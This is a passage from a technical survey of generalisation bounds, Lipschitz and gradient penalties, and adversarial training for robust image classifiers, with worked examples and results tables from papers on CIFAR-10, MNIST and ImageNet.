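Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case in which every bound of this kind fails. Each input has a few informative coordinates and a much larger number of noise coordinates. One gradient step produces a linear classifier, whose score for the correct class behaves as follows:

- On a new input, the informative coordinates contribute 4 and the noise contributes almost nothing, so the classifier is nearly always right.
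- On a training input, the classifier has also memorised the noise, which adds about 32, for a total of 36.
- If we reverse the noise in a training input, the total becomes 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets the altered input wrong.

The altered training set is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform bound therefore has to cover a classifier with almost no error on new inputs and 100% error on a possible training set, so the bound must be close to 1. This is true even if the bound covers only the classifiers that the algorithm returns, all of which have low test error. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network that had learned to separate two concentric spheres.

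*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can fail to explain why a particular algorithm generalises on a particular distribution, even though a classical theorem shows that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability.

Nagarajan and Kolter note that their result has limits. It applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions, although all existing techniques seem to give bounds of this type. It also doesn't rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation. In a 1-Lipschitz network, for example, the product of norms cannot grow with the training set. But controlling the product is not enough, since the ten orthogonal layers have a product of 1 and still get a vacuous bound. In his thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*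 (2021), Nagarajan turned to estimating the test error from unlabelled data, without using a measure of complexity.

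## Generalisation bounds for accuracy under attack

For adversarially trained networks, the gap between training and test accuracy is far larger under attack than on clean images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD attacks. Under attack, it classified 47% of test images correctly, about 50 points less than on the training images. Its clean test accuracy was 87%. Any image classified correctly under attack is also classified correctly without one, so clean training accuracy was at least about 97% and the clean gap was only 10 to 13 points.

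The robust generalisation gap is the difference between the worst-case loss on the test distribution and on the training set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x_i+\delta_i),y_i).$$

Two groups independently extended Rademacher complexity to this setting: Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, and Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*. Adversarial Rademacher complexity measures how well the worst-case losses of some network in the class can match random signs $s_i=\pm1$:

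$$\mathbb{E}\ \max_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x_i+\delta_i),y_i).$$

The worst-case loss under attack is itself a loss function, so the standard Rademacher generalisation bound applies. With high probability, the gap between the expected worst-case loss and its average over the $n$ training examples is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case loss class, plus a small term of order $1/\sqrt n$. The difficulty is to bound this complexity.

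### Why the standard proof breaks

The proof of the spectral complexity bound approximates the product $WX$ for each layer, where $X$ is a fixed matrix of the vectors that enter the layer. Under attack, $X$ is not fixed, because the worst-case input depends on the weights of every layer, including later ones.

Suppose a network computes $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for a single positive number $x$, and the correct label is positive. The attacker lowers the score by moving $x$ to $x-\epsilon$ if $v>0$ and to $x+\epsilon$ if $v<0$, so changing the sign of the last weight changes the input to the first layer.

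### Linear classifiers

For a linear two-class score $w\cdot x$ with label $y=\pm1$, the worst case has a formula. An ℓ∞ attacker does the most damage by moving every entry of $x$ by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which gives

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)=y\,w\cdot x-\epsilon\|w\|_1.$$

The loss of margin is the same for every input. If $\|w\|_2\le W$, then $\|w\|_1$ can be as large as $\sqrt d\,W$, which happens when all the weights have the same size. Writing $\mathcal R$ for the ordinary complexity of the scores and $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ for the adversarial one, Yin and colleagues prove that

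$$\max\Big(\mathcal R,\ c\,\epsilon W\sqrt{\tfrac dn}\Big)\ \le\ \tilde{\mathcal R}\ \le\ \mathcal R+\epsilon W\sqrt{\tfrac dn}$$

for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1. The dimension disappears if the class limits $\|w\|_1$ directly, as Khim and Loh do.

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) gives bounds for every combination of an ℓr attack and a limit on the ℓp norm of the weights. The attack adds a term to the bound that contains the factor $\max(d^{\,1-1/r-1/p},1)$, so this term does not depend on the dimension $d$ exactly when $1/r+1/p\ge1$. This condition holds for an ℓ2 attack on weights with bounded ℓ2 norm and for an ℓ∞ attack on weights with bounded ℓ1 norm.

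Yin and colleagues tested the effect of dimension with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 MNIST images. To enlarge an image without changing its ℓ2 length, they replaced each pixel of value $a$ with four pixels of value $a/2$. They also made versions with fewer pixels and the same length. The robust gap grew with the number of pixels, and an ℓ1 penalty on the weights reduced it.

They also prove that, for the class of deep ReLU networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most $r$, and inputs of length $B$, the adversarial complexity is at least proportional to $r(B+\epsilon\sqrt d)/\sqrt n$. Any bound for this class must therefore include the term $\epsilon\sqrt d$.

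### Surrogate losses

One way to handle attacked inputs that change with the network is to replace the worst-case loss with an upper bound that contains no maximum over perturbations. Khim and Loh treat the network as a tree of paths from input to output and let the attacker choose a different perturbation for each path. Their bound uses the layers' ℓ∞ operator norms and grows only with the square root of depth.

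The surrogate can greatly overstate the effect of a real attack. For example, the network $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has a score of 1 at $x=1$. With a positive label and $\epsilon=0.1$, a real attack lowers the score to 0.9. The tree version perturbs each path separately, so the first path receives 0.9, the second receives 1.1, and the score falls to 0.7. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues instead use a surrogate based on semidefinite programming.

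Both methods give valid upper bounds on the robust test error but not on the robust gap, because their training term is the surrogate loss, not the loss under attack.

A Lipschitz certificate also works as a surrogate. By the margin theorem, an ℓ2 attack can succeed only where the clean margin is at most $\sqrt2L\epsilon$. That condition involves no worst-case input, so the standard proof goes through with a higher threshold:

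$$\text{robust test error}\ \le\ \text{share of training margins at most }\sqrt2L\epsilon+\gamma\ +\ \text{the standard complexity term}.$$

For a class with a fixed $L$, such as 1-Lipschitz networks, the bound on certified accuracy thus has the same complexity term as the bound on clean accuracy, but it counts every training image without a large enough certificate as an error.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for particular attacks

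*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) bounds the error under three specific ℓ2 attacks. The simplest, the fast gradient method, moves the input a distance $\epsilon$ along the gradient of the loss. The proof follows the standard PAC-Bayes argument, except that noise in the weights also changes the direction of the attack.

Their complexity term is the standard one with $B$ replaced by $B+\epsilon$ and multiplied by

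$$1+\frac\epsilon\kappa\Big(\prod_{i=1}^N\|W_i\|\Big)\sum_{i=1}^N\prod_{j=1}^i\|W_j\|.$$

The product times the sum bounds how fast the loss gradient can change as the input moves. The constant $\kappa$ is a lower bound on the gradient's length. The theorem requires this bound because a very short gradient can reverse direction after a tiny change in the weights.

With ten orthogonal layers, $\epsilon=36/255$ and $\kappa=0.1$, the factor is about 15. If every layer has spectral norm 2 instead, it is about three million.

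For PGD, the factor contains a geometric series with one term per attack step. The series stays bounded if the steps are small compared with $\kappa$ and the gradient changes slowly, but otherwise it grows exponentially with the number of steps. With the same ten orthogonal layers and 15 steps of size $2\epsilon/15$, the factor is about 300 million. Extra steps strengthen real attacks far less than this, as Mądry and colleagues showed. The third attack replaces the fixed radius with a penalty of $\tfrac\lambda2\|\delta\|^2$, and its bound holds only if $\lambda$ exceeds the limit on how fast the gradient changes.

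The assumptions are also restrictive. The activations must be smooth, which excludes ReLU. The gradient must have length at least $\kappa$ for every label and at every point within $\epsilon$ of a possible input, so a single flat point of the loss violates the condition. Farnia and colleagues checked gradient lengths on training images, which cannot establish that the condition holds at all of these points. A bound for one attack also gives no guarantee against a stronger one.

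*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) works directly with the worst-case function, so its approach extends to various attacks. Its bounds for VGG networks, a family of convolutional image classifiers, exceed $10^9$ on CIFAR-10. In *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*, Sun and Lin (2024) derive bounds with the same spectral-norm term for networks that classify graphs. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) treats networks whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative algorithm. Its complexity measure contains no maximum over perturbations, so the standard tools apply directly.

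### Covering the worst-case losses

The direct approach is to cover the set of worst-case loss functions. It relies on the fact that two networks' worst-case losses differ by no more than their ordinary losses do at some allowed input. Suppose network A has a worst-case loss of 0.9 and network B has one of 0.7. At the input where A's loss reaches 0.9, B's loss is at most 0.7, so their losses differ there by at least 0.2. Networks that agree closely at every allowed input therefore have similar worst-case losses.

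Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, used this to give the first bound for deep networks. They cover the weight matrices themselves, since matrices that are close in operator norm produce similar outputs for every input. For $N$ layers of width $h$, the bound is of order

$$\frac{\tilde B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\ \prod_i\|W_i\|\ \cdot h\sqrt{N\log N},$$

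where $\tilde B$ is the largest possible length of a perturbed input. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) instead replaced the ball of perturbations with a finite grid and added every grid point to the dataset. The number of grid points is exponential in $d$, which costs an extra factor of at least about $\sqrt d$.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed the explicit dependence on width and dimension, apart from logarithms. As in the standard proof, they approximate a weight matrix $W$ by an average of simpler matrices, in this case matrices with a single non-zero entry. For every $X$ of limited size, the finite list of such averages contains a $W'$ with $W'X$ close to $WX$. They call a list with this property a uniform cover, and its size obeys the same kind of formula as the size of a cover for fixed inputs.

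One step of their proof needs a repair. The definition allows a different $W'$ for each $X$, but the worst-case inputs depend on the weights, including $W'$, so the choice is circular. A single $W'$ that is close to $W$ in spectral norm would work for every $X$ at once. Concentration inequalities for random matrices show that averages of the same kind can achieve this at the cost of another logarithmic factor. The theorem hides such factors anyway, so its form survives:

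$$\text{robust gap}\ \le\ \tilde O\Bigg(\frac{\tilde B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\ \prod_i\|W_i\|\ \Big(\sum_i\Big(\frac{\|W_i\|_1}{\|W_i\|}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}\Bigg).$$

Here $\|W_i\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $W_i$, and a smaller term for the failure probability is left out. This is the first version of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues, with $B$ replaced by $\tilde B$.

For an ℓ∞ attack, $\tilde B$ is at most $B+\epsilon\sqrt d$. On CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$, the added term is $\sqrt{3{,}072}\times0.031$, or about 1.7. With $B=14$ as before, $\tilde B$ is 15.7, so the attack raises the bound by only 12%. An ℓ2 attack of radius 36/255 adds 0.14, or 1%.

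The match with the standard bound is less exact than this suggests, because the later version by Bartlett and colleagues uses the row norm, and for an $h\times h$ matrix the sum of all entries can be $\sqrt h$ times larger. Xiao and colleagues call the difference relatively minor. The table applies the bounds to the ten orthogonal layers of width 1,024 from the previous section. As before, it uses 50,000 images and $B/\gamma=1$, and omits constants and most logarithms.

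| Bound | Complexity term |
|---|---|
| No attack, row norms | 145 |
| Attack, cover of the weights (2022) | 25 |
| Attack, grid of perturbations (2022) | more than 9,000 |
| Attack, uniform cover (2024), one non-zero entry per row | 163 |
| Attack, uniform cover (2024), typical dense matrices | about 4,200 |

The 2022 cover of the weights gives the lowest value, although its formula contains the width explicitly. For ten layers of this width, the uniform cover gives a lower value only if the absolute values of each matrix's entries add up to less than about 155 times its spectral norm. An orthogonal matrix of this size has spectral norm 1, and the absolute values of its entries add up to at least 1,024.

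### Similar bounds, different gaps

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the complexity of standard and robust generalisation is nearly identical. Yet the robust generalisation gap of Schmidt and colleagues' network was four or five times its clean gap, and a 12% larger bound cannot explain that difference. The bounds are loose enough to be consistent with gaps of any size, so the two results do not contradict each other, but similar upper bounds are also no evidence that the two tasks are equally hard.

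Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple case in which learning to classify accurately under attack takes more training examples than learning to classify unperturbed inputs accurately. The two classes are Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions with means $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where $\|\theta\|_2=\sqrt d$. The noise in each entry has standard deviation $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$. One labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error on unperturbed inputs. Ignoring constant factors, $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough to achieve the same error under ℓ∞ attacks of size $\epsilon$, and no learning algorithm can do well under these attacks with fewer than $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$.

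The formula for linear classifiers explains the difference. With one example, the weight vector is the true mean plus noise. The noise largely cancels when the classifier scores a new input, leaving a score of about $d$, but it adds up in $\|w\|_1$, which is of order $\sigma d$. An attack therefore lowers the score by about $\epsilon\sigma d$. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt n$, so the attack fails once $n$ is well above $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is of order $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$.

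In this model, the norm bounds for standard and robust learning are similar because the standard bound is far too pessimistic. Inputs have length about $\sigma\sqrt d$ and the ideal unit-length classifier has a margin of about $\sqrt d$, so the standard complexity term is roughly $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The bound therefore becomes useful only after about $\sigma^2$ examples, which is of order $\sqrt d$, even though one example is enough for standard learning. An attack with $\epsilon=\tfrac14$ barely changes the term, so the robust bound also requires order $\sqrt d$ examples, which is close to the number robust learning needs.

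The theorem describes growth with dimension but gives no figure for CIFAR-10, where $d=3{,}072$. With $\epsilon=\tfrac14$, $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ is only 3.5, so the unknown constants matter.

The type of data matters too. In a second data model, every entry is 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each entry to the nearer value before classification removes the perturbation and the need for extra examples. On MNIST, where images are nearly black and white, Schmidt and colleagues reached about 90% robust accuracy with a small generalisation gap. Norm bounds that hold for every distribution cannot distinguish these cases. *Does Order Matter* (2026) looks for a link between robust generalisation and the law of robustness, which does make assumptions about the data.

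### Bounds based on the Jacobian

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, use the slope at the training images instead of a product of norms. They approximate the loss as linear around each input, so that an ℓ2 attack raises it by at most $\epsilon$ times the length of its gradient. With $J$ for the network's Jacobian and $L_\ell$ for the Lipschitz constant of the loss, this gives the surrogate

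$$\ell(f(x),y)+\frac\epsilon2+\frac\epsilon2L_\ell^2\|J(x)\|_F^2.$$

For ℓ∞ attacks, the surrogate loss is the ordinary loss plus $\epsilon$ times a constant times the sum of the absolute entries of the Jacobian $J$. Its complexity is at most the complexity of the ordinary loss plus that of the Jacobian term. Wu and Li infer that the robust generalisation gap is larger than the standard one. The measured gaps are consistent with this, but a larger upper bound does not prove that the gap itself is larger. The surrogate also ignores curvature, so the loss under a real attack can exceed it. In addition, the proof treats the class of networks as fixed, although the limit on the Jacobian that defines the class comes from the training data.

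The bound still grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For the five-layer MNIST network in the experiments, which has about 109,000 weights and was trained on 1,000 images, the bound's complexity term is above 3,000. The table shows how the results changed as the weight of the Jacobian penalty increased. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, and gaps are in percentage points.

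| Penalty weight | Average $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ | Clean gap | Robust accuracy, training | Robust accuracy, test | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,280 | 10.5 | 81.8% | 69.2% | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 6.7 | 100% | 86.7% | 13.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 98.9% | 87.6% | 11.3 |

The strongest penalty reduced the squared Jacobian norm about 400-fold and raised robust test accuracy by 18.4 points. The gap between robust training and test accuracy shrank by only 1.3 points, so the other 17.1 points came from higher robust accuracy on the training images.

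## Penalties on operator norms and gradients

Training can also make a network less sensitive without fixing its Lipschitz constant at a chosen value. The trainer adds a penalty to the loss on clean images, and gradient descent finds a compromise between the two. An inequality for the loss under attack shows what such a penalty should reduce. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the network $f$, and $L_\ell$ that of the loss as a function of the logits. For any perturbation with $\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$,

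$$|\ell(f(x+\delta),y)-\ell(f(x),y)|\le L_\ell\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\le L_\ell L\,\epsilon.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every $\delta$ and every image, so we can take the worst perturbation of each image and average:

$$\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(x),y)+L_\ell L\,\epsilon.$$

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, gave this argument for controlling the Lipschitz constant during training. For cross-entropy and the ℓ2 norm, the loss has Lipschitz constant $L_\ell = \sqrt2$ with respect to the logits. Its gradient has entry $p_y-1$ for the correct class and $p_j$ for every other class $j$. The other probabilities sum to $1-p_y$, so the squared length of the gradient is at most $2(1-p_y)^2$, which is at most 2.

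With $L=1$, an attack of size 36/255 raises the average loss by at most 0.2. With $L=100$ the limit is 20, which is too loose to be useful, since a classifier that gives all ten CIFAR-10 classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3.

### An attacker with an average budget

For some losses, adding the Lipschitz constant to the clean loss gives the exact worst case against a stronger attacker. This attacker can move some images a long way and leave others alone, as long as the average distance is at most $r$. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, proved that if the loss is a convex function of the input, with Lipschitz constant $K$, the highest average loss this attacker can cause is exactly

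$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell+rK.$$

Suppose the input is a single number $x$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-x})$, which has Lipschitz constant $K=1$, and all the data lie at $x=5$. Moving every point by 0.1 raises the average loss by 0.0007, because the loss is almost flat there. Moving one point in a thousand by 100 keeps the average distance at 0.1 but raises the average loss by 0.095. As fewer points move farther with the same average distance, the increase approaches $rK=0.1$.

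The usual attacker, who can move each image by at most $r$, also stays within the average budget, so the formula covers that attacker. But as the example shows, the formula can overstate the damage by a factor of more than 100.

The loss of a deep network is not convex in the image, so the formula gives only an upper bound. Cranko and colleagues derive a limit on how far this bound can exceed the true value, using the loss's convex envelope, the largest convex function that never exceeds the loss. If the envelope is flat, the limit is all of $rK$, so it guarantees nothing about the bound's tightness. In a simulation with 100 random Gaussian-kernel classifiers on MNIST, the bound was close to the loss that PGD reached, but these classifiers are much smoother than a typical deep network.

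### Penalties on the weights

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add the squared spectral norms of all the layers to the loss:

$$\frac\lambda2\sum_i\|W_i\|^2.$$

The gradient of $\tfrac12\|W\|^2$ is $\sigma uv^\top$, where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value, $v$ is the unit vector that $W$ stretches most, and $u$ is the unit vector along $Wv$. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), this gradient has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). Subtracting a tenth of it lowers the largest singular value from 6.71 to 6.04 and leaves the other at 2.24. The same step with weight decay, which penalises the squared Frobenius norm, would shrink both by a tenth.

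The penalty takes little computation because one step of power iteration per training update is enough if it starts from the previous $v$. For convolutions, Yoshida and Miyato use the norm of the filter, reshaped into a matrix, instead of the norm of the full convolution. With a 3 × 3 filter, the full convolution's norm can be up to three times larger, since each input value enters up to nine overlapping patches.

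The spectral penalty was meant to improve accuracy on clean test images, and the experiments did not include attacks on the trained networks. Four combinations of network and dataset were each tested with two batch sizes. The spectral penalty gave the highest test accuracy in six of these eight cases, and weight decay did in the other two. With batches of 4,096 images, the spectral penalty beat weight decay by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points.

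Parseval networks instead push all the singular values towards 1. The penalty is $\tfrac\beta2\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$, and after each ordinary training step Cisse and colleagues take one step to reduce it:

$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^\top W.$$

This changes each singular value $s$ to $(1+\beta)s-\beta s^3$. With $\beta=\tfrac12$ it is a step of Björck iteration, but Cisse and colleagues used $\beta=0.0003$ on CIFAR-10, which only lowers a singular value of 2 to 1.998. Over many steps the matrices become nearly but never exactly orthogonal, so the method doesn't guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1. It adds negligible computation for small convolutional filters. For large dense layers, updating a random 30% of the rows at each step worked well. Parseval networks also replace the sum in a residual block with a weighted average, as Newhouse and colleagues later did for transformers.

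### Penalties on the slope at the data

Other penalties measure the slope at the training images. By the same linear approximation that Wu and Li use, a small attack of size $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $\epsilon\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2$ in the ℓ2 norm and $\epsilon\|\nabla_x\ell\|_1$ in the ℓ∞ norm. If the gradient is (0.3, −0.4) and $\epsilon=0.1$, these increases are 0.05 and 0.07. A natural penalty against ℓ∞ attacks is therefore

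$$\lambda\,\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell(f(x),y)\|_1.$$

Minimising a gradient-norm penalty requires differentiating the gradient, which takes a second round of backpropagation. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, avoid this by comparing the loss at $x$ with the loss a distance of 0.001 away in the attack direction. They consider penalising either the average gradient norm in a batch or the largest. The largest is closer to a Lipschitz constant, but they warn that even the maximum over the whole training set can be far below the true constant.

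The loss gradient with respect to the input equals $J^\top(p-e_y)$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits, $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ the vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. This gradient becomes small whenever the network is confident and correct, even if the logits are steep. A penalty on $\|J\|_F^2$ still penalises steep logits in that case. Computing $J$ exactly takes one backward pass per class, but $\|J^\top v\|^2$ for a vector $v$ of random signs equals $\|J\|_F^2$ on average and takes only one pass. An early alternative, the deep contractive network, penalises the Jacobian of each layer separately. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), this increased the average perturbation needed to fool the network but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

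Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, penalise the longest row of the Jacobian, which is the slope of the steepest logit. No lead of one class over another can change faster than twice this slope. Their method estimates the squared row lengths by averaging

$$v\odot(JJ^\top v)$$

over random sign vectors, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. It then picks the row with the largest estimate and computes that row's length exactly. If $J$ is again the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), then $v=(1,1)$ gives (21, 53) and $v=(1,-1)$ gives (−3, 29). Both point to the second row, and their average, (9, 41), contains the exact squared lengths. An earlier method based on power iteration returns 1 instead of 2 for the matrix diag(2, 1) in about 30% of random starts. Tsyganov and colleagues report that networks trained with their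 penalty generalise better than those trained with earlier Jacobian penalties, and that it makes recommender systems more robust to attack.

Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, start from a different norm. They treat the network as a member of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions whose norm is never smaller than the Lipschitz constant. Nobody can compute this norm for a deep network, so they penalise lower bounds on it, such as

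$$\max_{x,\ \|\delta\|_2\le1}\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_x\|\nabla f(x)\|_2,$$

squared and added up over the classes. The maximum over $x$ covers the current batch, so only the steepest image contributes to the gradient, and five steps of gradient ascent find $\delta$. Neither penalty uses labels, so unlabelled images would also work. Bietti and colleagues combined these penalties with a cap on the spectral norms, which control the kernel norm from above. With only 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a VGG network reached 51.3% test accuracy with weight decay, 54.8% with the gradient penalty above, and 55.3% with a loss-gradient penalty plus the cap.

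Weight penalties reduce the slope bound everywhere, including in regions that contain no images, so they may lower accuracy without any benefit. Penalties on the slope at the training images avoid this, but a small slope there may not carry over to new images. Yoshida and Miyato observed this in networks trained without such a penalty, where the loss gradient shrank at the training images during training but grew at the test images, along with the generalisation gap.

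### Tests under stronger attacks

Cisse and colleagues tested Parseval networks with the fast one-step attack. They give its strength as a signal-to-noise ratio, which the table converts into the length of the perturbation relative to the image. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | 0.3% | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 90.2% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
| Parseval | 96.3% | 93.0% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
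| One-step adversarial training | 95.5% | 91.2% | 86.8% | 84.9% |

Parseval training helped against the weakest attacks and slightly improved clean accuracy, but its advantage nearly disappeared when the attack size reached 2.2%. Even an attack of that size changes each colour value by only about 1.4/255 on a typical image, while the usual limit is now 8/255. The attack method was also weak, since iterative attacks reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to nearly zero at small radii.

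Later tests of weight penalties were less favourable. Bietti and colleagues attacked VGG networks on CIFAR-10 with 40 steps of ℓ2 PGD and found that controlling the spectral norms alone did not make them robust. Gradient penalties helped, especially against small perturbations. Cranko and colleagues ran 100-step PGD against Parseval networks with $\beta=\tfrac12$, which lost more accuracy on three datasets than a Gaussian-kernel classifier with a Lipschitz constraint. But for CIFAR-10 the attack changed features that another network had extracted, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on pixels.

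Gradient penalties have held up better. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) tested them against attacks that included some that use no gradients. Adversarial training was about five points more robust than a gradient penalty against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255 and 8/255, but took more than twice as long.

The strongest result comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They took a pretrained Swin transformer, an attention-based image classifier, and trained it on clean ImageNet images with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at three ℓ∞ limits, and the time per batch.

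| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training, three PGD steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

At 4/255, the penalised network came within 4.5 points of the adversarially trained one. Its training took 63% as long and used no attacked images. The adversarial training was designed for a limit of 4/255, so its lead at 1/255 or 2/255 might have been larger with a smaller training radius.

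Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the weaker results of earlier work mainly to ReLU. They replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELUs, which have a similar shape but no kink, and the gradient penalty then gave nearly the same clean and robust accuracy as adversarial training. With ReLU, clean accuracy fell sharply and robust accuracy barely rose. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slope at an image doesn't indicate the slope of the next piece. The gradient of the penalty also doesn't account for neurons that a small change to the weights would switch on or off.

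A penalty can also seem to work because of gradient masking, which makes gradient attacks unreliable, as it does the CLEVER score. Training can cause masking by flattening the loss at each image but leaving it steep a short distance away. One symptom is that similar attacks give very different results. Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with squared error and random target vectors instead of cross-entropy. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, its accuracy was 83.9% under 40 small PGD steps from a random start, but 39.0% under ten larger steps of a nearly identical attack. Its true robust accuracy on those images was therefore at most 39.0%.

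*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compares accuracy under a one-step attack with accuracy under AutoAttack, and treats networks that depart from the usual relationship as suspect. It tested Jacobian penalties at three strengths, and none produced an outlier. The outliers were networks trained against a one-step attack at 16/255 and one network with clipped gradients. However, AutoAttack has itself overestimated robustness in earlier cases cited by *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024). That paper also describes networks that kept 80–90% accuracy under standard PGD although other attacks could break them completely.

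### Smaller constants with the same decisions

Rescaling the logits changes the Lipschitz constant but not the predictions or certified radii, so a smaller Lipschitz constant need not mean a more robust network. For example, a two-class network might have a lead of 1 at some image, falling with a slope of 10 towards the decision boundary, which is 0.1 away. The table shows the effect of rescaling the logits at this image. The bound comes from applying the loss inequality to the lead with $\epsilon=0.1$.

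| Logits multiplied by | Slope of the lead | Clean loss | Bound on attacked loss | True worst loss | Length of loss gradient | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 2.69 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00005 | 10.0 | 0.69 | 0.0045 | 0.1 |

A penalty on the Lipschitz constant favours the first row, and a strong penalty on the loss gradient favours the last. The Lipschitz constant or the loss gradient can fall by a large factor while the image remains exactly as easy to attack. This may partly explain why Saito and Roy found much smaller Lipschitz bounds in networks trained on squared error than in those trained on cross-entropy, since squared error sets fixed targets for the outputs while cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger logits.

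The sum of squared spectral norms can fall even when the network computes the same function. Two layers with norms of 10 and 0.1 contribute 100.01 to the sum. If we divide the first layer's weights by 10 and multiply the second's by 10, a ReLU network without biases gives the same outputs, but the sum is 2. Batch normalisation, which divides each channel by its standard deviation, also cancels any rescaling of the weights before it. Bietti and colleagues left it out of their networks because they feared it would interact with the spectral norms.

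The product bound can also rise as a network becomes more robust. When Bietti and colleagues trained against PGD with larger perturbations, the steepest change they could find near the training images fell, but the product of spectral norms grew. They suggest that keeping a ball around each image on the correct side of the boundary may require a more complex function than classifying only the image itself. The two quantities did not diverge in this way under the other methods they tested, and their gradient and perturbation penalties in particular controlled both more tightly.

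## Combining Lipschitz regularisation with adversarial training

Adversarial training is closely related to penalising operator norms, although it trains on attacked images and does not compute the norms. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved that one form of PGD training is equivalent to penalising the operator norm of the Jacobian at each training image. A penalty on the norms of the layers limits the slope everywhere, not just at the training images, so it could still be a useful addition to adversarial training.

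### An attack step as a step of power iteration

The attack in the theorem tries to change the logits as much as possible, whatever the label. For the ℓ2 norm, it looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2.$$

Suppose no ReLU switches on or off anywhere in the ball. The network is then linear there, so $f(x+\delta)-f(x)=J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian at $x$. One PGD step does the following:

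1. A forward pass computes the change in the logits, $J\delta$. Dividing it by its length gives a unit vector $u$.
2. A backward pass computes $J^\top u$, which is the gradient of the attack's objective.
3. The attack adds a multiple of this gradient to $\delta$ and projects the result back into the ball.

If the multiple is very large, the old $\delta$ hardly affects the sum, and the projection returns a vector of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient. The whole step is therefore

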